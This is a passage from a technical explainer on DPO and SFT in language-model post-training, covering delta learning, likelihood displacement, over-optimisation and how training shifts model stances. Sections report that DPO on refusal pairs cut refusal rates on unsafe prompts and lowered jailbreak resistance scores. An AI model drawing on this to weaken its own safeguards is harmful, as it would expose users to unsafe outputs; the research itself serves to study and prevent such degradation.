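The 3B model scores only 0.3 points below the checkpoint, so this example shows only that a model can learn from models about as strong as itself. Another run in the same paper is better evidence that it can learn from weaker ones. The chosen answers came from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which scores 66.2%, and the rejected ones from Qwen 2.5 0.5B, which scores 39.2%. DPO on these pairs still raised the checkpoint to 79.8%.

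In a toy experiment, Geng and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B to include bold headings in its answers, and it used 5.9 on average. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, because the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it at 6.1. Preferring three headings to two taught the model to use more headings, even though three was fewer than it usually used, and nothing in the pairs indicated how many were enough.

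The team also proved a version of the hypothesis for linear classifiers, which sort points into two classes. Each classifier corresponds to a direction in space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the correct one. Let α be the cosine of this angle, with α₀ for the student, α_c for the better teacher and α_r for the worse teacher. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it along the difference between the teachers' directions. Its accuracy rises at first if

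(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀ × s > 0

Here, s measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. The first term is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other and the student is imperfect, even if the student is better than both. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular, so s is usually small. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of possible pairs of teachers with accuracies of 70% and 60% improve a student that is 80% accurate. The proof uses a simpler loss than DPO, with no reference model and no sigmoid, and training has to stop before the teachers' errors build up.

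### How large a gap, and between which models

For a full post-training run, Geng and colleagues paired answers from Qwen 2.5 3B with answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. DPO on these pairs raised the checkpoint's average over eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. DPO on the official Tülu 3 pairs, whose chosen answers came largely from much stronger models, raised it to 63.0. The 0.4 difference means little because the researchers, like the Tülu 3 team, picked the best of several random seeds. But the Qwen pairs took about 6% as much computing to generate and saved roughly $10,000 in fees for GPT-4o's scores.

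The 3B model is weak on average, but it scores 63.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, where the SFT checkpoint scores 31.2. Some of the checkpoint's rise to 42.6 may therefore come from chosen answers that were better than its own.

The team measured the effect of the gap by training the checkpoint on answers from each of the 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored a sample of each model's answers from one to five. Average performance rose with the gap between the two models' scores until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Better chosen answers also helped, but mostly only until they matched the quality of the checkpoint's own. DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model improved the checkpoint more than SFT on answers from the 72B model, though the checkpoint had already had SFT on strong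 answers and may have had little left to gain from more.

DPO does not always improve a model, even when the preferred answer in each pair is better than the rejected one. Pairing the 72B model's answers with those of the 14B or 32B model made the checkpoint worse. Both answers in these pairs were much better than the checkpoint's own, and training made both less probable. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was teaching the checkpoint to avoid good answers.

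Models that had already been through full post-training also gained much less. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, and its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training on the reversed pairs instead lowered the average to 63.2, and SFT on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7. The order of these results supports the hypothesis, but the gain is small compared with the SFT checkpoint's six-point gain.

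### Delta learning in Olmo 3

Further SFT on reasoning traces from Qwen3 32B had harmed Olmo 3 Think. Ettinger and colleagues then used delta learning, pairing the same traces with worse answers and running DPO, and the model improved. They credit the contrast within the pairs with extending the model's reasoning beyond what SFT alone could achieve and preparing it for reinforcement learning.

When a judge picks the pairs, the gap between the chosen and rejected answers can also be too small if every model in the pool is strong. Geng and Lambert say the Olmo team fixed its preference data by making sure the pool included weak models, using the worst answer as the rejected one, and adding pairs labelled by model size. They say the developers of SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face, arrived at a similar design.

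### The case for better chosen answers

Pan and colleagues collected five answers of varying quality for each UltraFeedback prompt, ranked them with a reward model and labelled them best, high, medium, low and worst. They then trained the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint on different combinations of these answers. The gaps below are differences between the average reward scores of the chosen and rejected answers.

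| Pairs | Average score of chosen | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | – | 12.7% | 76.8% |
| Low over worst | −4.90 | 3.64 | 25.8% | 79.3% |
| Medium over worst | −4.18 | 4.36 | 26.7% | 78.6% |
| High over worst | −3.22 | 5.32 | 30.9% | 79.5% |
| Best over worst | −0.93 | 7.61 | 36.5% | 80.4% |
| Best over low | −0.93 | 3.97 | 34.5% | 80.8% |
| Best over medium | −0.93 | 3.25 | 34.2% | 80.2% |
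| Best over high | −0.93 | 2.29 | 33.6% | 79.0% |

The AlpacaEval 2 win rate depends mostly on the chosen answer. The "low over worst" and "best over low" pairs have similar gaps, but their win rates differ by 8.7 points. When the best answer is the chosen one, shrinking the gap from 7.61 to 2.29 lowers the win rate by only 2.9 points.

A second experiment kept the chosen answers and replaced only the rejected ones. Widening the gap between the two from 1.92 to 3.54 raised the win rate by 1.4 points, and in another set, widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 raised the win rate by 0.8 points. Improving the chosen answers at a nearly constant gap raised the win rate by 7 to 9 points.

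Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen answers matters most and that performance rises with it on every benchmark, but their GSM8K scores don't support this. Those scores vary by 1.8 points whether the chosen or the rejected answer changes, and they show no steady trend as the chosen answers improve. On a smaller data set of 4,603 prompts, every combination of chosen and rejected answers lowered the IFEval score, though by less when the chosen answers were better.

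The team also proved that DPO is nearly the same as SFT when the chosen answers are fixed, the rejected ones are always fresh samples from the current policy, and β is small. The gradient weight then stays near a half. The probabilities of all answers add up to 1, so the average of ∇log π over the policy's own samples is zero, and the rejected answers have almost no average effect. This leaves an SFT update on the chosen answers and a mild KL penalty. In the experiment, SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers gave a win rate of 35.8%, and DPO with fresh rejected answers gave 37.6%.

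### Whether the two findings conflict

The findings are mostly compatible because the teams asked different questions. Geng and colleagues asked whether a quality gap between chosen and rejected answers can improve a model whose own answers are already as good as the chosen ones. Pan and colleagues asked whether a developer who can get both benefits more from a better chosen answer or a worse rejected one. Training on even their "low over worst" pairs doubled the checkpoint's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, though they don't report how the checkpoint's own answers score on the scale used to rate the answers in the pairs.

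A formula in Pan and colleagues' paper connects the two. If the chosen and rejected answers come independently from two distributions, π_c and π_r, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × [π_c(y | x) / π_r(y | x)]^(1/β)

This doesn't require the Bradley-Terry assumption. If β = 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, π_r cancels π_ref and the policy equals π_c. The policy can then be no better than the chosen answers, which is the intuition for emphasising their quality.

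The result changes when the rejected answers are worse than the reference model's own. As an example, we can treat every GSM8K answer as either right or wrong and use the accuracies from the Llama experiment, with β = 1.

| Answer | Reference model | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen / rejected | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.760 | 0.757 | 0.444 | 1.70 | 0.93 |
| Wrong | 0.240 | 0.243 | 0.556 | 0.44 | 0.07 |

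The ideal policy is right 93% of the time, far more often than the model that wrote the chosen answers. The real checkpoint reached only 81.5%, but it moved in the same direction. Pan and colleagues' formula therefore predicts delta learning, and their result that DPO and SFT are nearly equivalent holds only when the rejected answers are about as good as the policy's own.

The gap had little effect in Pan and colleagues' experiments, which is also consistent with Geng and colleagues' finding that widening the gap stops helping once it is large enough. The two teams used different scoring scales, so readers can't tell from the published figures whether all of Pan and colleagues' gaps were past that point.

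They do disagree about what happens when the chosen answers are better than the checkpoint's own. Pan and colleagues' win rates kept rising with the quality of the chosen answers, while Geng and colleagues' average scores levelled off. On AlpacaEval 2 itself, the pairs from the small Qwen models gave 36.1% and the official Tülu 3 pairs gave 32.8%, even though GPT-4o rated the Tülu 3 chosen answers higher (4.44 out of 5, against 3.98).

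The way each team varied quality may explain this. Geng and colleagues changed the model that wrote the answers, whereas Pan and colleagues used a reward model to select an answer for each prompt. Pan and colleagues' best answers are therefore the ones the reward model scored highest, and the GPT-4 judge behind AlpacaEval 2 may reward the same traits. This would also explain why the choice of answer mattered so much less on GSM8K, where a program checks the result, but neither team tested this explanation.

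Developers should use strong answers when they can get them, at least for chat, but they may still gain from pairs with a clear gap in quality when they can't. The best-and-worst rule in Apertus 1.5 raises both the quality of the chosen answer and the gap. Xu and colleagues cite delta learning in support of the rule, but we can't tell from its success which of the two matters. Pan and colleagues cite work by Khaki and colleagues in which a randomly picked rejected answer did about as well as the worst one.

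### How a judge's taste enters the pairs

DPO can't separate what makes an answer good from what a judge likes. Suppose a judge slightly prefers longer answers, and 24 equally good answers have lengths spread evenly between 100 and 1,000 tokens. Two answers picked at random would differ by 300 tokens on average. The best-and-worst rule always picks the longest and the shortest, which differ by about 830. The rule thus turns a slight preference into a large, consistent difference in length within the pairs. Averaging several ratings may not help much, since Xu and colleagues found that their judge's scores for four qualities were highly correlated.

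Geng and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they had GPT-4o relabel their pairs from the two small Qwen models. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule 80.5% of the time, and models trained on the two sets of labels had similar average scores, 62.9 with GPT-4o's and 63.4 with the size rule's. But the model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer on AlpacaEval 2 and did worse there, probably because the test corrects for length. In the original pairs, the chosen answers averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 776, so a preference for longer answers can't explain why those pairs worked.

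During work on Olmo 3, Geng and Lambert saw models improve on hallucination tests but seem to hallucinate more in ordinary use, which they attribute to length bias. To encourage concise replies from Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues adjusted the lengths of answers in its preference data.

Labelling by model size avoids the judge's taste but brings in the larger model's faults. Qwen 2.5 3B is better than the 1.5B model at most tasks but easier to jailbreak, or trick into answering harmful requests. On one set of jailbreak prompts, the 3B model scores 49.0 for resistance and the 1.5B model 77.7. DPO on their pairs lowered the Tülu 3 checkpoint's score from 87.7 to 62.3. The 3B model's weaker resistance can't be the whole cause, because the score also fell to 73.0 with the Llama pairs, where the larger model resists better, and to 68.7 with the official Tülu 3 pairs. All three sets use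 the same prompts, and Geng and colleagues suspect that too few of these are cases where a better answer would show the model how to resist.

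## How preference optimisation can lower the probability of good answers

Even with good preference pairs, DPO can make the chosen answers less probable, because its loss depends only on each chosen answer's probability relative to that of the rejected one.

### A lower loss with a rarer answer

The earlier worked example had β = 0.1 and reference log-probabilities of −20 for the chosen answer and −18 for the rejected one. Suppose training lowers these to −24 and −26. The implicit rewards are 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4 and 0.1 × (−8) = −0.8, so the margin is 0.4 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.513. But the chosen answer's probability is now e⁻⁴, or about 2%, of what it was before.

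| Policy: chosen, rejected | Change from reference | Chosen answer's probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −16, −18 | +4, 0 | 55 times as high | 0.513 |
| −20, −22 | 0, −4 | Unchanged | 0.513 |
| −24, −26 | −4, −8 | 2% of what it was | 0.513 |

Lowering the probability of the rejected answer is often the easier way to reduce the loss. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) plots the loss for a reference model that gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. With β = 0.1, raising the chosen answer's probability to 1 would add only 0.09 to the margin. Lowering the rejected answer's probability to 0.001 would add 0.46, and lowering it further would add more, without limit.

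Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement when the chosen answers' average log-probability falls while the loss improves. This is common, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report both the chosen and rejected answers becoming less likely. In *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the chosen answers' log-probability under a small Qwen model rose slowly at first and then declined. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected answers also fell on test pairs, so the fall isn't confined to the training data.

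The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so any probability these answers lose must go to others. The two texts in the example started with a combined probability of only 17 billionths, so losing it would hardly matter on its own. But the same update can also lower the probability of other good answers that resemble them, and raise the probability of bad ones.

### When the two answers are too alike

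Razin and colleagues first looked for displacement in a very simple setting. They fine-tuned three models to give one-token replies to prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs, each with a different prompt.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability | Some tokens that gained |
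|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes (lower case) |

The shift in the last row is harmless because the probability moved to another spelling of the same answer. In the other rows, some of the probability moved to tokens with a different or even opposite meaning. Displacement occurred here with a single prompt and one-token answers, including in models that had skipped SFT, although earlier researchers had blamed it on long answers, large data sets or the SFT phase.

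Preference optimisation can lower the probability of a good answer because of how a model scores tokens. The model represents the context as one vector and each token as another, and a token's score is the dot product of the two. Training on a one-token pair moves the context vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose each vector were a single number, with 1 for Yes, −1 for No and −2 for Never. Preferring No to Never then moves the context by −1 − (−2) = 1, which is towards Yes. After one such step, with the token vectors held fixed, the score of Yes rises by 1, while No falls by 1 and Never by 2. If No started at 85%, Yes at 10% and Never at 5%, they end at 53%, 46% and 1%. No has become more likely relative to Never, but both have lost probability to Yes.

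Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, but the same thing can happen when the chosen and rejected tokens share most of their meaning. Subtracting one token's vector from the other's cancels what they share and leaves a direction that may have little to do with the chosen answer.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES. Let S⁺ be the sum of the context vectors at every position in the chosen answer, and S⁻ the same sum for the rejected one:

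CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − |S⁺|²

The researchers computed the score for every pair in two public data sets and ran DPO on subsets of 512 pairs with low, medium and high scores. On UltraFeedback, the probability of the chosen answers fell more in subsets with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest-scoring subsets. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the fall in probability.

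In the refusal experiment, displacement made two assistants refuse unsafe prompts less often, although the only aim of the training was to make them refuse more. The team sampled two answers to each prompt from each model, Llama 3 8B Instruct and an instruction-tuned Gemma 2B, and labelled refusals as preferred over other answers. The models already refused most of the prompts, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. After DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell similarly on test prompts.

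This is strong evidence that displacement can undo safety training, but the setup made that unusually likely. All the prompts were unsafe, and most pairs contrasted two answers of the same kind. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved many general assistants, including Zephyr and Tülu 2, so displacement on ordinary preference data is probably often harmless.

### When the rejected answer is already unlikely

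Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trace the lost probability to a different cause. The update for a rejected answer is an SFT update in reverse. It lowers the rejected token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability, so the most likely of these other tokens gets the largest boost. The table shows how one such step of size 1 changes the scores, leaving out the update for the chosen answer.

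| Token | Before | After lowering D | After lowering A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 89.0% | 74.3% |
| B | 15% | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| C | 4% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Lowering D reduces its probability by less than one percentage point, yet A gains nine points, mostly from B and C. If B was a good answer, the model now gives it about half as often, although no pair marked it as bad. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. Lowering A instead raises the probability of every other token. The squeezing effect is strongest when the rejected answer is already improbable and the model strongly favours one token, as is typical with off-policy pairs.

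To test this, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked many kinds of answer, including rephrased versions of the chosen and rejected ones. All of these became less likely during DPO, but the sequence made up of the model's top choice at each position, given the chosen answer's tokens up to that point, became more likely. Its log-probability rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data, a larger rise than SFT had produced for the chosen answers. The top choices needn't form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability could explain why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

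*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) later found the same pattern in experiments with pairs of programs, including when DPO followed SFT, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found it in a small Pythia model trained on human preferences about dialogue. A theoretical analysis, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), also attributes squeezing to the updates for rejected answers, which grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. Ren's later *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds that the effect strengthens during training because DPO keeps making the rejected answers less likely.

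The two accounts are compatible, but they call for different precautions. Sampling rejected answers from the policy should reduce squeezing, since the model is more likely to give those answers, but it can also produce pairs whose two answers are nearly identical. The refusal pairs came from the models being trained, and those models' refusal rates still fell sharply.

### Why some decline is normal after SFT

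Developers often run SFT on the chosen answers before DPO, as the original DPO paper recommends when no SFT checkpoint exists. *From r to Q* (2024) shows that the chosen answers should then be expected to lose probability. For answers drawn from the reference model,

average of log(π/π_ref) = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

A KL divergence is never negative, so this average can't rise above its starting value of zero. In the earlier two-answer example, the reference model gave each answer a probability of 0.5 and the policy gave them 0.9 and 0.1. The log-ratios are 0.59 and −1.61, and their average under the reference model is −0.51, even though the policy has only shifted probability from one answer to the other.

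SFT on the chosen answers makes the reference model's samples resemble them, so the chosen answers' average log-ratio should also fall. This argument is approximate, because SFT on a limited data set doesn't reproduce the distribution that the answers came from. In a summarisation experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the chosen answers' implicit rewards fell below zero when SFT came first but stayed above zero without it.

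The probability of chosen answers can fall even as a model improves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) compared models whose chosen answers had fallen in probability by different amounts. Win rates rose with larger drops up to a point, then fell. Some of the decline may also be a correction. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a DPO step raises an answer's probability when people prefer that answer more often than the policy's implicit rewards predict, so an answer that the policy already overrates should lose probability.

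Ren and Sutherland found that the decline during DPO was steeper after longer SFT, which fits their explanation, since SFT concentrates probability on fewer tokens. They tried including the rejected answers in SFT as well, so that these answers would not already be improbable when DPO lowered their probability. This made the SFT checkpoint slightly worse, and ChatGPT preferred it to the ordinary one in 47% of comparisons. After both models had four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the one trained on rejected answers in 69% of comparisons and Claude in 60%. After six passes, the figures were 67% and 54%. The models were small.

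### Pairs that stay wrongly ranked

DPO can also leave the rejected answer more probable than the chosen one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Most of the preference-trained models tested scored below 60% on common data sets. On one of these, the DPO versions of Zephyr and Tülu 2 ranked 42% of pairs correctly, while a perfectly optimised model would typically have reached 99%.

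Let c be the reference log-probability of the rejected answer minus that of the chosen one. The policy ranks the pair correctly only if training shifts the difference by at least c, which means a margin of at least βc and a loss no higher than −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1:

| Reference model's preference for the rejected answer (c) | Loss needed for a correct ranking | Gradient weight at that point |
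|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.598 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A log-probability gap of 50 isn't extreme for long answers. If every token has a probability of 0.5, an answer 100 tokens longer than the other has a log-probability 69 lower. For such a pair, the gradient weight approaches zero long before the ranking changes. Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue pairs and found that fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs had switched order when the loss on held-out pairs reached its minimum.

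A better SFT model doesn't remove the problem. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026), Yuan, Yu and colleagues tested reference models built from Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback. Even one already trained on preferences gave the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one in about 45% of pairs. They propose treating the reference model as neutral on those pairs. In the last row of the table, the margin would then start at −5 instead of 0, and the gradient weight at 0.99 instead of 0.5. The weight would stay above 0.5 until the policy ranked the pair correctly, but the reference model would no longer restrain the policy on those pairs.

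Ranking accuracy is an imperfect measure of whether DPO has worked. Part of the low score comes from the chosen answers being longer. Averaging log-probabilities per token raises Zephyr's accuracy from 42% to 54%. A model can also write better answers without correctly ranking two answers written by other models. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell.

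### Longer answers and over-optimisation

The late fall in win rate is an example of over-optimisation, where further training improves the measure being optimised but makes the answers worse. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues studied it by training Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three preference losses and seven values of β. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the data set.

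As the policy moved away from the reference model, win rates rose and then fell. The results fit a curve that other researchers had found for reinforcement learning with a reward model:

win rate = d × (a − b log d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b depend on the model and data, and the curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). With a loose constraint, the largest models often did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest models got worse almost immediately. IPO, the loss with a finite target, was less prone to this problem than DPO.

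DPO can over-optimise answer length. Rafailov and colleagues cite a study by Park and colleagues in which answers kept getting longer throughout DPO, even after their quality stopped improving. In their own experiments, length explained more of the variation in implicit reward for the smallest model than for the two larger ones. They suggest that a model with limited capacity relies on simple features such as length. Length isn't the whole problem, because adding a length penalty didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

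### Changing the loss

The most direct remedy for displacement is to add an SFT term on the chosen answer:

L = L_DPO − α log π(chosen)

In the refusal experiment, this stopped the refusal rates from falling. However, α is hard to choose. With β = 0.1, the DPO part pushes the chosen answer up with a strength that is at most 0.1 and shrinks as the margin grows, while the SFT term pushes with a constant strength of α. Cho and colleagues note that with the common setting α = 1, the SFT term is at least ten times as strong. When they trained a small Qwen model for 100 passes on 1% of UltraFeedback, this loss drove the chosen answers' probabilities towards 100% and took the policy far from the reference model.

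DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty only when the chosen answer falls below its reference probability. It subtracts λ × max(0, −r) from the margin, where r is the chosen answer's implicit reward. In the opening example r is −0.4, so with λ = 5 the margin drops from 0.4 to −1.6, and the fall to 2% now raises the loss to 1.78, well above its starting value. But once the chosen answer is back at its reference probability, the penalty is zero, and the policy can again reduce the loss just by lowering the rejected answer's probability. In a toy experiment by Cho and colleagues, DPO-Positive prevented the fall but hardly raised the probability of some chosen answers, and it still raised the probability of some answers that were in no pair.

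The paper's own method, Bounded-DPO, limits how much the rejected answer can add to the margin. It replaces the policy's probability of the rejected answer in the DPO loss with the average of the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. That average can't fall below half the reference probability, so with β = 0.1 the rejected answer can add at most 0.07 to the margin. The table compares the methods on Qwen2.5 models after SFT on the chosen answers.

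| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Cho and colleagues ran each setup once, and IFEval has only 541 prompts, so many of these gaps could be due to chance. Neither older remedy beat plain DPO in all three columns. Preventing displacement therefore seems to help at most slightly on ordinary data, unlike in the refusal experiment.

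Restraining the updates for rejected answers may also weaken generalisation. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the effects of raising the probability of chosen answers and lowering that of rejected ones. Lowering the probability of rejected answers had no clear effect on prompts like those in training, but it affected unfamiliar prompts later in training. The results suggest that this effect may partly explain why DPO generalises better than SFT.

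Length normalisation did better than the standard loss in the Apertus 1.5 trials. It counters the influence of answer length but doesn't prevent displacement, because the average log-probability per token can still fall for both answers. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses another modified loss to reduce the influence of length, and reports better performance with answers 10 to 40% shorter.

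### Filtering pairs and stopping early

Developers can also keep the same loss and remove pairs whose answers are too similar. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length. DPO on these pairs raised refusal rates more than DPO with an SFT term did on the full set. Computing the scores takes one pass of the data through the model and no training. However, the method discards most of the data, since it worked only when they kept 15% of the pairs or fewer. For refusals, a team could get much of the same effect by pairing each refusal with an answer that complies, because such pairs tended to have low scores.

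Early stopping limits over-optimisation and the late stages of squeezing, and it saves compute. But developers can't use the loss to decide when to stop. In Chen and colleagues' Pythia run, the win rate fell while the loss on test pairs was still improving, and Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found almost no relationship between DPO's loss and the quality of the summaries. Developers therefore have to save several checkpoints, generate answers from each and have people or an LLM judge compare them. Stopping early also leaves more of the wrongly ranked pairs uncorrected.

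## What each phase changes in behaviour, values and internals

SFT and DPO affect the quality of a model's answers, the opinions it expresses, how much its answers vary and how it represents text internally. Most of the evidence suggests that SFT influences the model's opinions more than DPO does, even though DPO is the phase that trains on preferences.

### How SFT sets a model's stances

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked the opinions models express at many points during post-training. They used 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty, based on prompts from people in 75 countries. At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. The researchers averaged these probabilities to measure the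 model's stance. Two of them checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

The team fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on either WildChat or Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model had generated. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and the probability neared its peak within the first 9% of training steps. Training on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01, but raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15.

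Both data sets contain opinions, although neither was meant to teach them. Among the examples that touched on the 11 topics, GPT-4o labelled 72.3% of WildChat's as neutral and 67% of Alpaca's as supportive. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, and in a sample of 500 neutral ones, 62% were closer to refusals than to balanced discussions. Much of the neutrality that the models learned from WildChat was therefore GPT-3.5's tendency to decline to answer.

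Google DeepMind's interpretability team found something similar for safety. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal 2026 report, the team ran SFT on versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained. On safety tests, these models scored close to the production versions, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team warns that the result may not hold for other model families, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of DPO.

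### Why ordinary preference data changes stances less

Bhatia and colleagues continued training their SFT models on UltraFeedback or on Anthropic's dialogue pairs, using DPO, PPO or SimPO. The table shows how training on UltraFeedback changed the probabilities of supportive, neutral and opposing answers.

| Topic | DPO | PPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.07, −0.13, +0.06 | +0.05, −0.05, +0.01 | +0.11, −0.10, 0.00 |
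| Immigration | +0.02, −0.12, +0.10 | +0.11, −0.10, 0.00 | +0.18, −0.17, −0.01 |
| Climate change action | +0.01, −0.10, +0.10 | +0.20, −0.18, −0.01 | +0.27, −0.24, −0.03 |

The researchers describe these changes as minimal. That is reasonable for DPO, but SimPO's shift of 0.27 on climate change is larger than the 0.15 that SFT on Alpaca added to support for immigration.

They attribute this to the chosen and rejected answers in these data sets, which usually take nearly the same stance and differ in length, tone or writing style. If both answers to a question about immigration avoid taking a side, training on the pair does little to make the model start taking one.

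To test this, they built preference pairs whose answers deliberately differed in values. For 9,453 prompts, a larger Qwen model wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. One version of the data always marked the supportive answer as chosen, and the other always marked it as rejected. The next table covers the 3-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT on WildChat. Each cell gives the rise in support when the pairs favoured support, then the rise in opposition when the pairs favoured opposition.

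| Topic | DPO | SimPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | +0.53 / +0.46 | +0.15 / +0.02 | 0.00 / +0.08 |
| Abortion | +0.84 / +0.90 | +0.43 / 0.00 | −0.01 / +0.01 |
| Climate change action | +0.44 / +0.57 | +0.24 / +0.02 | +0.05 / +0.04 |
| Death penalty | +0.30 / +0.81 | −0.01 / −0.01 | 0.00 / +0.14 |

DPO can clearly change a model's stances when the two answers in a pair disagree. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO strengthens stances that SFT already favoured and moves the model only partway towards others. The immigration results fit this conclusion, but the abortion results don't, because SFT had left the model almost always neutral on abortion and DPO then pushed it strongly in whichever direction the pairs favoured.

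The comparison between methods is less reliable. DPO ran at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, 20 times the rate for PPO and SimPO and ten times the rate in the original DPO experiments. The higher rate may explain part of DPO's larger effect. The results for the models trained on Alpaca can't show whether it does, because the paper reports identical changes for Llama and Qwen, which is almost certainly a mistake.

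### How post-training amplifies majority opinions

Real training data usually contains a mixture of opinions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied that mixture directly. They took multiple-choice questions from surveys of American adults and compared two groups at a time: Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with no more than a high-school education, or evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. They reworded half of these questions in 25 ways each and built 11 training sets, in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

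Three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters went through five training paths, all beginning with SFT. One path stopped there, and the others continued with DPO, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or both in either order. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The stages before the last one used a balanced mixture, so any leaning had to come mostly from the last stage.

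The researchers counted how often a model's answer matched each group's most common answer. If Democrats supplied 70% of the training answers and the model matched them 85% of the time, it had amplified the majority by 15 points. A model that always matched the majority would score 25 points on average across the unbalanced mixtures from 10% to 90%. The results are averages over all three models and all three pairs of groups.

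| Training path | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 |
| SFT, GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 |

SFT and the paths ending in DPO amplified the majority most. On questions the training data didn't cover, the models still moved towards the majority, but by less than the imbalance in the data. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their answers roughly matched the mixture in the data, even on covered questions.

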